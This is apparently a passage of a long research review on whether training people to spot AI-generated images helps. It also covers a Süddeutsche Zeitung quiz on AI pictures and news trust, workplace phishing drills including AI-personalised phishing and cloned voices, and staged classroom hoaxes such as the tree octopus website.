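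Geissler and colleagues suggest that participants in Guo and colleagues' experiment lost trust because of the headlines, since they were judging a story as well as a picture. The results support this explanation, because general tips that had little to do with AI pictures lowered belief in true headlines as much as the tips about AI images did. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* shows that advice can have a similar effect on written cancer news. But Chen and colleagues' participants saw no headlines, so headlines cannot explain their result.

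The effect of image type is harder to assess because none of the three teams compared types within one experiment. Geissler and colleagues used images of cities, groups of people and nature as well as portraits, and a face alone may give people less to check. But Guo and colleagues' pictures covered accidents, funny stories and strange phenomena, and trust fell in that study too.

Another possibility is that some studies' photographs were easier to recognise as real than others'. Without training, people recognised 84% of Geissler and colleagues' photographs as real but only 64% of Chen and colleagues' real faces, and they gave Guo and colleagues' true headlines an average rating just below the midpoint. A little more suspicion changes far more answers about doubtful photographs than about ones that look plainly real. The early tests of Bad News used famous headlines, which may have hidden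 players' suspicion in the same way.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. Averaged over both of Geissler and colleagues' experiments, the written cues and the cues with examples each lowered accuracy on photographs by about three points, and the game lowered it by nearly five. Chen and colleagues found a five-point drop after one lesson, which is well within the uncertainty around those figures.

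### Cues that go out of date

Four of the five example fakes in Geissler and colleagues' lesson came from DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, and the fifth was the picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket. Several of the cues concern hands and garbled text, but newer generators render hands and text much better. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some generators could already write coherent text, and that tips would need frequent updating.

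The flaws in AI faces change quickly from one generator to the next. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 100 faces from each of five generators. They found malformed teeth in 20% to 50% of the StyleGAN3 faces but in none of those made with Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5. Unnaturally smooth hair was absent from the StyleGAN faces but present in 20% to 50% of the GPT-5 ones. Checking for malformed teeth would not help a person spot GPT-5 faces, and they might take good teeth as a sign that a face was real.

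In their experiment with 524 people, faces from newer generators were not always harder to spot. Lessons based on the catalogue improved accuracy in most conditions, and the 342 people who returned five months later showed no significant decline. This is much more encouraging than the two-week results of Geissler and colleagues' first experiment. Lessons about one generator tended to work better than general ones, which is a problem for people who cannot know which generator a forger will use.

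Forgers can also discard images with obvious flaws. Chen and colleagues' participants recognised 78% of the StyleGAN3 faces but only 50% of the StyleGAN2 ones, even though StyleGAN2 is the older system. The lessons had used StyleGAN3 faces, and the StyleGAN2 faces had no obvious flaws. Amy Dawel, a psychologist at the Australian National University, says in AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that lessons on flaws have had limited success partly for this reason. Her team instead teaches people to notice overall qualities that distinguish AI faces from human ones. According to ANU Reporter's account of the research, published under the same title, a new group in a different country improved as much as the first. However, the team used StyleGAN3 faces, which Chen and colleagues' participants found easier to recognise.

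### How well people do with recent fakes

Recent measurements of how well people spot AI images vary a great deal with the material. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 people on pictures like those submitted in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. Looking for badly drawn hands doesn't help with a picture of a dented door. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but on images from the two strongest generators, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max, they scored 48.5% and 51.0%, no better than guessing.

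Portraits are easier to judge, at least when the AI ones come from mid-2025 generators. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people judged real portraits and ones made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and got 85.2% right. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) breaks the results down into 85.7% accuracy on real portraits and 84.7% on AI portraits.

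In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 Americans silent video clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants recognised 61.5% of the AI clips and 63.5% of the real ones, with a d′ of 0.66 and no general lean towards either answer. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports similar results from a much larger set of about 17,850 videos, each judged by three reviewers, who were right about 60.3% of the time on generated clips and 71.9% on real ones. Some fakes are much harder to spot than these averages suggest. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) found that 87 participants recognised 79% of clips that animated a still image but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description.

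Xue and colleagues collected their answers in November 2025, so even that measurement describes generators that are now a year old.

### What a lesson can still teach

Looking more closely does not help when a fake has no visible flaw, as with Ternovski and colleagues' clips, so a lasting lesson has to teach people to check evidence outside the picture.

One option is reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online. Geissler and colleagues consider it effective but too slow and demanding for every suspicious image, and propose that lessons recommend it for images people are unsure about. It works best on old photographs reused with false captions. A search may find no earlier copies of a newly generated image or a genuine new photograph, so an empty result does not prove that an image is fake.

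Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained reviewers and AI screening with provenance records such as Content Credentials, which attach information about a file's origin. AI screening alone would not be enough. The four AI models they tested never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A missing provenance record is weak evidence that an image is fake, since many genuine photographs have none. Teaching people to distrust every picture without a record would again make them doubt genuine photographs.

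Lessons could also teach people how unreliable their judgments are. Xue and colleagues' participants ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high on average. The least accurate quarter expected to get 59% of the clips right but got 45%. People who were surer of their judgments than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share clips they took to be real, although this is only a correlation.

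Fooling people seems well suited to correcting this kind of overconfidence, as it was with the false experts in advertisements. Xue and colleagues cite earlier research in which feedback on performance lowered people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In Geissler and colleagues' study, however, the group that received feedback became, if anything, more confident. The difficulty of the fakes may matter, because people who spot several obvious fakes in a row have little reason to doubt themselves.

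## A newspaper quiz on real and AI-generated pictures

In early 2025, thousands of readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung took an online quiz that asked them to pick out AI-generated pictures, and they did hardly better than guessing. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) compared them with readers who took a different quiz. Afterwards, those who had taken the picture quiz trusted every outlet in the survey slightly less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, but they visited its website a little more often and fewer of them cancelled their subscriptions.

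### Two quizzes with nearly the same pictures

The newspaper emailed its subscribers and showed a pop-up window to 1% of visitors to its website between 25 February and 9 March 2025. A computer randomly assigned the 17,199 people who took the quiz to one of two versions.

Readers of the AI version saw three pairs of news pictures, each with one photograph and one AI-generated image. For each pair, they said whether the left picture, the right picture, both or neither came from AI. The control version used the same photographs but replaced each AI image with the real picture that the researchers had altered to make it. Readers of that version said in which countries the pictures were taken, again choosing from four answers. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on the task (4 minutes 20 seconds for the AI version, 3 minutes 54 seconds for the control).

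Readers got 28% of the questions right in the AI version, compared with 88.4% in the control quiz. Someone guessing among the four answers would average 25%. More than a third of readers got none of the three pairs right, and only about 2% got all three.

The 28% figure gives little information about which mistakes people made. A reader who answered "none" believed a fake, one who answered "both" doubted a photograph, and one who picked the wrong picture did both. The slides group all of these answers together as wrong, so they can't show whether readers leaned towards belief or doubt.

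The difference in difficulty also makes the experiment harder to interpret, because any effect could come from failing a quiz or from thinking about AI. Campante and colleagues checked this in the control group, where people who found the quiz hard behaved much like those who found it easy. This is only partly reassuring, because few people found the control quiz as hard as most people found the AI quiz.

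### Whether readers learned the answers

A quiz works like a reveal only if people find out they were wrong. Neither the slides nor the plan the researchers registered beforehand, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante 2025), mentions telling readers the right answers.

The newspaper may well have shown readers the answers before asking them to rate the quiz's difficulty from 0 (very easy) to 6 (very hard). In the AI version, the average rating was 5.3 among readers who got nothing right and 2.7 among those who got everything right. Only 63 of the 3,063 readers who got nothing right gave a rating of 2 or lower. If they had not seen the answers, one would expect more of them to be confidently wrong, as many people were when judging AI video clips. But people who are guessing often know that they are guessing, which could produce the same pattern.

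In either case, the quiz was a mild form of deception. Readers could see from the question that some of the pictures might come from AI, and nobody presented a fake as news. The quiz included no advice on telling real pictures from AI-generated ones.

### Less trust, more visits

Right after the quiz, readers rated how problematic they found it that realistic disinformation is now easy to create and spread. Those who had taken the AI version were more concerned by 0.31 standard deviations, a rise from about 5.5 to 5.7 on a scale of 0 to 6. Nearly everyone was therefore very concerned even without the AI version.

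Participants also rated their trust in six outlets and platforms on a scale with a maximum of 3. ARD and ZDF are Germany's public broadcasters, and Bild is its best-known tabloid. The last column shows each fall in trust divided by the spread of people's answers.

| Outlet | Average trust, control group | Change after AI quiz | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.06 |
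| ARD/ZDF | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.05 |
| Bild | 0.82 | −0.049 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −0.06 |

All six falls are statistically significant, but only because the sample was so large. The fall for the Süddeutsche Zeitung equals the fall that would result if one reader in fifty had lowered their answer by one step.

Campante and colleagues put the fall at 0.05 standard deviations in their 2026 slides. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) had put it at 0.1 in a working paper with the same title. They don't explain the difference, but it probably comes from the choice of measure, so the effect need not have shrunk. The figure of 0.05 is close to the typical fall for a single outlet. Their index, which combines the answers about all the outlets, fell by 0.037 points. Its standard deviation is 0.397, so that is a fall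 of about 0.09 standard deviations, which rounds to 0.1. The index has a small standard deviation because people differ less on a combined score than on a typical single answer, as their particular likes and dislikes partly cancel out.

The researchers linked the survey answers of about 6,000 people to their activity on the newspaper's website. In the three days after the quiz, those who had taken the AI version made 2.5% more visits than the control group. They averaged nearly five visits a day, so this is about one extra visit for every three people over the three days. The estimate is only a little more than two standard errors from zero. It was smaller over longer periods and not significant for days six to ten taken separately.

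More surprisingly, subscribers who had taken the AI version were 1.1 percentage points more likely to still be subscribers five months later, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 2.1 points. About 96.5% of the 6,158 subscribers in this analysis had stayed, so if the groups were of equal size, roughly 90 people cancelled in the AI group and 126 in the other. The difference was not significant after two months, but it grew from then on.

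Oddly, visits returned to normal within a couple of weeks while the gap in subscriptions kept widening. Readers may think about their subscriptions only occasionally, so a small change in how they value the newspaper takes months to appear in the figures. The slides contain no direct evidence for this, and the effect needs a second test because it rests on a few dozen cancellations.

### How demand can rise while trust falls

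Campante had expected something like this. According to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, Campante got the idea by reading coverage of deepfakes before the 2024 American election and reasoning that trustworthiness becomes more valuable as it becomes scarce.

The researchers turned this into a simple model. Readers want accurate information, but every outlet's reports contain some noise, meaning that they stray from the truth to some extent. The model measures noise as a variance (σ), and the noisier an outlet is, the less demand there is for it. Generative AI adds the same amount of noise (Δ) to every outlet. A trustworthy outlet can check pictures and sources, and so keeps only a fraction (α) of the added noise:

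ordinary outlet's noise = σ + Δ

trustworthy outlet's noise = σ + αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1

Suppose a newspaper has a noise of 1 and a social media feed has a noise of 4. The slides specify only that demand falls as noise rises, so suppose also that a reader divides their time in proportion to accuracy, defined as 1 divided by the noise. AI then adds 4 units of noise.

| | Newspaper's noise | Feed's noise | Newspaper's share of reading |
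|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| After AI, newspaper offsets nothing | 5 | 8 | 62% |
| After AI, newspaper offsets 90% (α = 0.1) | 1.4 | 8 | 85% |

If the newspaper does nothing, it loses readers because its advantage over the feed shrinks from four times as accurate to only 1.6 times. If it removes most of the added noise, its reports are still less reliable than before, so a sensible reader trusts it less. But the reader also turns to it more, because the feed has become so much worse.

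In this example the newspaper gains only if it removes more than three quarters of the new noise. If the noise had started at 2, it would need to remove more than half. The model therefore predicts that AI fakes help only those respectable newspapers that can keep most of the fakes out.

The experiment fits the model's broad prediction, but it supports the mechanism less well. For the mechanism to work, readers must think the alternatives have got worse by more than the Süddeutsche Zeitung has. Trust in Bild and Instagram did fall by more points than trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, but relative to the spread of answers, the falls were all about the same. Among the people whose visits the researchers could follow, trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell significantly, but trust in X and TikTok did not. An extension of the model predicts that trustworthy outlets can charge more, but the amount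 readers said they would pay for a subscription did not change.

*AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news* (Price, 2025), an article for a publishers' trade body, reports a 3.5% rise in willingness to pay among the readers who struggled most with the quiz. The slides show a similar pattern for visits and retention. Over the first five days, visits rose by about 2.6% among readers who found the quiz hard and 0.5% among the rest, while retention rose by 1.6 and 0.7 percentage points, respectively. These differences are well within the margin of error, and Campante and colleagues note that they did not randomly assign difficulty.

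Another study gives some support to the idea that people seek help once they know their own weakness. Assenza, Cardaci and Huber, in *Fake News*, asked people to judge the accuracy of news items in two rounds of ten, and after the first round told some of them how susceptible they were to fake news. Most had overestimated their skill. Those who were told their susceptibility were willing to pay more for protection against misinformation. Similarly, in the advertising research, people took the problem more seriously after seeing proof that they had been fooled.

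### A follow-up survey and a second experiment

In February 2026 the researchers ran a further survey of 1,683 people, which they present in the slides as evidence on longer-run effects. They found no significant difference between the AI-quiz and control groups in concern about misinformation or in trust in any outlet. The estimated difference in concern was −0.02 standard deviations, precise enough to rule out anything near the original rise of 0.31.

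The simplest explanation is that the change in opinions had faded, as the effects of fact-checks and media literacy tips did within a week in the United States. But the sample was different from the first one, so the survey can't show that the same people's opinions had changed back. Its respondents' average trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung was also 2.997 out of 3, which means almost all of them gave the newspaper the highest possible rating. Readers who had come to trust it less may not have answered.

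The team also ran a larger experiment, described in a September 2025 registration titled *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025). The team first planned to include about 100,000 of the newspaper's subscribers, then raised the number to about 150,000 in an update published after the experiment had ended. It randomly divided the subscribers into three groups. One received an email linking to an article on recognising deepfake videos, with a quiz that pointed out after each question what to look for. Another received a link to an ordinary article, and the third got no email.

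The design is a clear improvement in two ways. The group that got no email shows how readers normally behave, and the group sent an ordinary article shows the effect of getting any email. The newspaper also gives readers some help this time, which is closer to the model, where a good outlet gains by reducing the noise. The experiment finished on 1 October 2025, but the July 2026 slides include no results from it. It recorded only browsing and subscriptions, so its results will not show whether readers learned to recognise deepfakes.

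### Whom the result applies to

Of the people who took the first quiz, 94% already subscribed to the newspaper, and about half were over 60. They were older than the readership as a whole, whose largest group is between 40 and 60. They had chosen to take part, and they rated their trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung near the top of the scale.

Even within this group, the extra visits came from people who already read the newspaper a lot. Those who made about 11 visits a day before the quiz made 2.3% more afterwards, while those who visited about once every three days showed no change.

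People who don't trust any reliable outlet might respond quite differently. In the model, readers turn to whichever source they believe has held up best, and they can be wrong about which that is. Somebody who trusts a conspiracy channel might take the same quiz, conclude that the mainstream media are full of fakes, and watch the channel more. The experiment could not have detected this, because the researchers saw visits only to the Süddeutsche Zeitung's own site.

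The newspaper also had a commercial interest in the result. One of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works there as a data scientist, and the team estimates that the better retention would be worth €456,000 a year. This doesn't show that anything went wrong, and the researchers registered their main outcomes in advance and reported that trust in the newspaper fell. But they analysed several time periods and many subgroups, and the effects on behaviour are small, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the result would be valuable.

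Nobody tested readers on new pictures after the quiz, so the data can't show whether they became better at recognising AI pictures or started doubting genuine ones. For anybody running demonstrations, this is the most important gap. Short lessons with examples can improve detection, but this quiz offered no lesson. Visiting a good newspaper more often may be a sensible response to discovering that you can't judge pictures yourself, but choosing a reliable source is a different skill from judging pictures.

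### What a question about trust measures

Researchers who study demonstrations usually ask people how much they trust the media, and treat a drop in trust as harm. The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment suggests that these answers predict behavior poorly. The Germans who learned that they had watched a deepfake also rated recorded media as less credible, but nobody checked whether they then used it less.

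One reason for the mismatch is that survey respondents rate a newspaper on its own, whereas readers choosing news compare sources. A reader whose estimate of a newspaper's accuracy falls from 98% to 97% should rate it slightly lower, but should still choose it over a source that has dropped from 70% to 50%.

The researchers also measured trust and behavior at different times. Readers answered the trust questions minutes after a quiz in which most of them had done badly, so their answers may partly reflect a passing mood. The researchers counted visits over the following days and cancellations over the following months. The averages also don't show whether the readers who lost a little trust were the same ones who visited more often.

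People's predictions of their own behaviour seem no more reliable. *It's All Fake News!* (Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 637 participants in which perceiving misinformation and disinformation in the news lowered intentions to consume it, whether from traditional media, social media or AI. In the German study, both concern about misinformation and actual reading increased. The studies differ in country and method, so the comparison is loose, but an organiser who asks an audience whether they plan to follow the news less could easily get a misleading answer.

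Who gets the blame can also affect which media people doubt. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports that most news coverage of misinformation explicitly blames social media, and that in two experiments such coverage made people trust news on social media less and print news more. The quiz included no such blame, and trust fell a little everywhere. An organiser who explains where a fake is likely to circulate and who is likely to catch it might therefore direct people's doubt better than one who only shows them that they can't spot it.

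## Simulated phishing emails at work

The German newspaper could follow its readers for months because it ran the website they visited. Employers can follow staff in the same way through work email. Many send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate a trustworthy sender, as in the parcel-service example, to get a click or a password. These drills fool thousands of people repeatedly, often for a year or more, and the mail software records what each person does.

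### One cycle of a drill

UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, sent its staff a simulated phishing email about once a month in 2023. The security team chose each email from a training company's library, such as a notice about a new vacation policy, and set the mail filters to let it through. Employees who clicked the link saw a page explaining that the email was a simulation and giving advice on spotting the next one. The software logged the click, the time spent on the page, and whether the employee pressed a button at the end to confirm they had finished. Staff who did not click got no lesson.

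Security researchers call this embedded training. The theory is that people learn best while doing a real task, with feedback right after a mistake. Someone who would delete a general notice about phishing has a reason to read one just after being fooled, which trainers call the teachable moment. In their advertising research, Sagarin and colleagues give the same reason for fooling people. In *Protecting People from Phishing*, Kumaraguru, Rhee and colleagues (2007) tested two early versions of embedded training in the laboratory and found that both worked better than ordinary security notices.

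As a measurement, though, a drill has the weakness that Wixted described, because it records only what people do with fakes.

### The hospital trial

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of these drills, covering 19,789 employees and ten different emails. The hospital had randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page. The other groups got either a static page to read or an interactive one with questions. Each type of page had a generic version and a contextual version, which used the email the person had just fallen for.

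| Page shown after a click | Average click rate over the ten emails | Median time on the page | Lessons completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error page (control) | 13.8% | – | – |
| Generic, static | 12.2% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| Generic, interactive | 11.9% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Contextual, static | 12.0% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Contextual, interactive | 12.1% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

The training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, and the type of lesson made little difference. The content of the email had a much larger effect, with only 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about a suspended Outlook account and 30.8% clicking on one about the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

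The 1.7-point effect is an average over everyone in the training groups, including the many people who had not yet clicked and so never saw a lesson. The effect on those who had seen one may therefore be several points. But few of them read it, as between 37% and 51% of visits to the lesson pages, depending on the version, ended immediately, and more than three quarters lasted under a minute.

People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than people who got the same kind of lesson and never completed one. With static pages, each additional completed lesson was associated with about 18% higher odds. Completion wasn't randomly assigned, so the first result may reflect conscientious staff being more likely to finish, and the second may arise because only people who keep clicking can complete several lessons. Ho and colleagues point out that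 neither explanation fits both kinds of lesson well, and they think the interactive pages probably did teach something.

### When the lesson made things worse

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an earlier and longer trial, which followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months from July 2019. Each person received eight fake emails. Half the staff were sent to a voluntary lesson if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and the other half got no lesson.

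| | With lesson | Without lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on fake emails | 3,593 (about 6.1%) | 3,087 (about 5.2%) |
| Dangerous actions | 2,730 (about 4.6%) | 2,155 (about 3.7%) |
| People who clicked on two or more | 801 | 647 |

The lesson therefore seems to have made staff more likely to fall for the next email. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of respondents who remembered the lesson page agreed that seeing it "made me feel safe", and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. One possible reason for the result is that staff thought the page had stopped a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

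Interviews with 25 employees of a Swiss company in a second trial supported this (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*). Some had mistaken the lesson for a security feature. Others had come to believe that phishing emails at work are only tests. As far as one employee knew, they had never received a real phishing email at work, and they had fallen for two of the three fake ones.

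That trial lasted six weeks and covered 4,554 staff, and this time the training helped. Among people who had fallen for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who got the lesson. But a short email warning that another failure would mean compulsory training worked about as well. So did a lesson sent the next morning, which weakens the case for teaching people at the moment they make a mistake. Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from being reminded that phishing exists. Most interviewees had not read the lesson, and those who had said they already knew the rules and had clicked because they were busy.

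The two trials may have had different results because a reminder wears off. The emails came a few weeks apart in the second trial but about two months apart on average in the first, and earlier research had found that the effect of a drill lasts roughly 10 to 30 days.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, provide some further evidence that drills can backfire. They analysed 17 drills sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one drill clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who didn't. Most of that gap arises because some people are generally more likely to click than others. After adjusting for this, they estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the data can't separate the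 effect of the lesson from that of the click.

The effect depended on the design of the page. It largely disappeared when the lesson dealt with emotions and mental shortcuts, or urged people to report suspicious mail, and grew slightly when the lesson marked the suspicious details in the email. Annotated examples were also the most effective lesson in the image experiments, but people in those experiments were already looking for flaws, while employees reading email first have to think of looking.

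*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable recent result. The study followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies through 2024. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a lesson, and the failure rate halved within six months. However, the study had no untrained group, and the success rate of individual emails ranged from 0% to 36%, so a few emails that were easier to spot in the later months could have produced the same decline. In Lain and colleagues' second trial, compulsory lessons had no measurable benefit for the people who failed most often.

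### Whether staff start doubting genuine mail

The large trials by Ho and colleagues and by Lain and colleagues did not compare how trained and untrained staff treated genuine mail, so they cannot show whether the drills taught staff to tell phishing from genuine mail or to be more cautious about all mail.

The emails that staff report to the security team are partial evidence of how well they judge what they receive. In the 15-month trial, staff used a button to report 7,191 suspicious emails that were not part of the drill. Of these, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so fewer than one in five was dangerous. Microsoft's employees seem to be no more accurate. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) used 93 randomly chosen emails that employees had reported, and experts judged 82 of them harmless.

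These figures don't show blanket distrust, because they are not false alarm rates. Nobody counted the genuine emails that staff received and left alone. There must have been a vast number of them, which alone could make most reports mistaken. Mistaken reports also took little work to handle, since software sorted most of them and the company's IT department had to look at about 1.5 a day. Lain and colleagues reasonably advise staff to report whenever they are in doubt.

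Ignoring a genuine email is a worse mistake, and it leaves no record. The hospital's most successful fakes were about vacation policy and the dress code, which real personnel departments also write about. An employee who learned to ignore such messages would do well in the next drill but might miss a real change to their leave.

Smaller experiments that did include genuine material had mixed results. CyLab, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a laboratory study in which 28 people judged websites before and after a 15-minute break. Those who spent the break reading training materials became better at recognising phishing sites but had more false alarms. In a test by Morfin with 31 people at a university and no untrained group, false alarms rose from 3.9% to 9.3% after an interactive lesson, and overall accuracy fell slightly. However, a field trial of PhishGuru,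 an early embedded training system, found that training did not make its 515 participants less willing to click on links in legitimate messages. I would give that result the most weight because it comes from people using their own email. It is also the only one of the three studies that tested a lesson delivered after a click.

People are fairly good at judging emails when asked to. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants judged invented workplace emails and correctly identified 88.8% of the legitimate ones and 74.7% of the phishing ones. That is a d′ of about 1.9, higher than any group achieved in Geissler and colleagues' image tests. Participants leaned towards judging emails legitimate. An email has more to check than a picture, including the sender's address and where the link leads.

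### Whether drills damage trust in the employer

Most of the 25 employees whom Lain and colleagues interviewed approved of the drills, and several were relieved to have made the mistake in a test. But about 200 people had been invited, the company had run drills for years, and employees who resent them may not volunteer for an interview. Other studies that Lain and colleagues review found that drills strained relations between staff and management. Ho and colleagues cite research linking drills to stress and reduced confidence in one's ability to cope.

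In the 15-month trial, the company cancelled one planned email, which imitated a request from the chief executive, because it confused staff. A drill that uses a real manager's name can make people hesitate over that manager's real messages. None of the large trials measured trust in the employer with and without drills, so the size of any damage to that trust is unknown. The research on debriefed volunteers suggests that the damage depends partly on how courteously the organiser reveals the trick. The hospital told its staff that their results would not affect their employment, which probably helped.

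### Emails written by AI, and cloned voices

AI makes convincing fakes cheap to produce, both for criminals and for the people who run drills. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that sent 101 people either ordinary phishing emails or personally tailored ones. Only 12% clicked on the ordinary emails, compared with 54% for both the emails written by human experts and those AI wrote without help. Each group had about 25 people, too few to detect a modest difference between the experts and the AI, and the models tested are now old.

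Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on about 7,700 university employees. They searched for each person's email address, collected the public information they found, and had a language model use it to personalise the phishing emails. This nearly tripled the click rate. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the team work, recommends including personalised attacks in training and advises organisations to assume that some accounts will be compromised anyway.

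These experiments measure how well the bait works, not whether falling for an AI-written email teaches people more than falling for a clumsy one. Personalised drills would at least correct the belief that phishing is always generic, but they also remove many of the flaws that lessons teach people to look for. If the email is fluent and mentions a real project, an employee has to check the sender or the link, or ask the colleague directly.

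Research on voice phishing is at an earlier stage. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* describes a survey experiment in which 4,100 American adults heard or read staged scam calls. Depending on the call, up to 36% said they would or might comply. People who often used AI were no better at recognising AI voices than people who never did. Participants knew they were in a survey, so the 36% figure is a rough guide to what they would do on a real call.

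*It Really Worked!* is the closest thing to a drill with a cloned voice. Researchers staged scam calls with 14 people, in seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a familiar voice and what appeared to be a trusted number. The sample is too small to estimate how often such calls succeed. A drill like this also carries an unusual risk, because someone who learns to hang up on a frightened voice that sounds like a relative's may one day hang up on a real relative. Teaching people to call back on the number they already have avoids this, since a real relative will answer.

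### What carries over to news and video

The drills recorded what people did on an ordinary working day, without a survey question prompting them to look closely. The interviews suggest that much of what a drill does is prompt people to look closely, so a public demonstration may mostly act as a reminder that lasts a few weeks.

Organisers of media demonstrations could also copy the hospital's method, which compared randomly assigned groups on the same emails and followed them for eight months. The choice of email affected the results many times more than training did, and the same is probably true of deepfakes, so showing an audience one fake before a lesson and a different one afterwards proves very little about the lesson's effect. A media trial would also need to test people on genuine clips as well as fakes.

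Workplace drills also differ from news in how doubts get resolved. An employee who doubts an email can report it to someone who knows the answer and, in some companies, soon learn whether the doubt was justified. A mistaken report does little harm. A person who doubts a video of a politician usually has nobody to ask, so the doubt may remain, and a mistaken doubt does nothing to improve their next judgment. Advising people to report any email they doubt therefore makes sense, but advising them to disbelieve any news they doubt would not.

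Lain and colleagues also propose replacing the trick with something more like a fire drill, in which the email announces that it is a test and asks staff to practise a task, such as reporting it. They have not tested this, but it would keep the reminder and the practice without misleading anyone. A video version could show people a labelled fake and ask them to check whether any reliable outlet had carried the story.

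## Hoaxes staged in classrooms and on screen

Employees can guess that a few of the emails they receive are tests, but pupils have much less reason to expect a false website from their teacher, and hardly anybody expects a newsreader to invent the news. Hoaxes in classrooms and on television work because people trust whoever presents them, and the organisers may lose that trust by staging them.

### The octopus that lives in trees

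The Pacific Northwest tree octopus is an invented animal with a convincing website. According to Live Science's *Kids Believe Literally Anything They Read Online, Even Tree Octopuses*, somebody named Lyle Zapato created the site in 1998. The site has photographs, an appeal to protect the species, a history of trappers who hunted the octopus to decorate hats, and a reference to the "Kelvinic University branch of the Wild Haggis Conservation Society".

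Donald Leu, an education researcher at the University of Connecticut, used the tree octopus site to test 53 of the best readers among 13-year-olds at schools in poor districts of Connecticut and South Carolina. *Save the Pacific Northwest tree octopus* (Loos, Ivan and Leu, 2018) describes how each pupil got a made-up message from another class asking whether the site was reliable. They had to find the site, give three reasons for their verdict and summarise the most important information. Of the 53 pupils, 27 called the site very reliable and only six called it unreliable. All six had just had a lesson that used the same site to teach them to be suspicious online.

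The lesson helped some pupils recognise the fake it had used. Leu's team did not test them on a second hoax, so we can't tell whether they had learned to check websites or only remembered this one. McGuire's students were also well protected against arguments they had already seen refuted, but poorly protected against new ones.

*What Is New about the New Literacies of Online Reading Comprehension?* (Leu, Zawilinski and colleagues, 2007) reports that the pupils told investigators not to trust information online, yet most judged the site reliable. Reading Rockets, an American literacy organisation, similarly reports that 25 top pupils, picked from a pool of 800, had said in a survey that you can't trust everything you see online. Like the readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the pupils did not reliably act on what they said about trust.

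Some pupils kept arguing that the tree octopus was real even after the researchers told them it was a hoax, as Shanahan (2011) recounts in *What Tree Octopi Can and Cannot Teach Us about Reading Comprehension*.

In 2017 Loos repeated the test with a Dutch class of 27 children aged 11 and 12, who thought they were doing a reading exercise. To avoid prompting them to think about reliability, he asked whether they would sign if Greenpeace wanted to save the octopus, and counted a yes as belief in the site. Only two children recognised the hoax, one by reasoning that octopuses live in the sea and the other by searching online and finding a Dutch article about children believing what they read on the internet. Several of the rest were shocked, because they had had lessons on judging online information during the past year. Loos told the class the truth and gave them further training, but reported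 no later test.

The Dutch questions probably made the hoax harder to spot. The first was which country the animal lived in, so an adult introduced by the class teacher had already implied that it existed. Shanahan, a reading researcher, argues that children may be less wary of a website simply because a teacher or professor sent them to it. He adds that believing in an obscure octopus has almost no consequences for a child, and that scientists had just announced a real new species of purple octopus from the same part of the world.

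Pupils who believe a classroom hoax seem to have a fair defence. Nearly everything a teacher hands out is genuine, so a sensible child needs strong evidence before calling any of it fake. A teacher who reveals the hoax without explaining this may lead pupils to doubt classroom material more readily, though such doubt is rarely useful.

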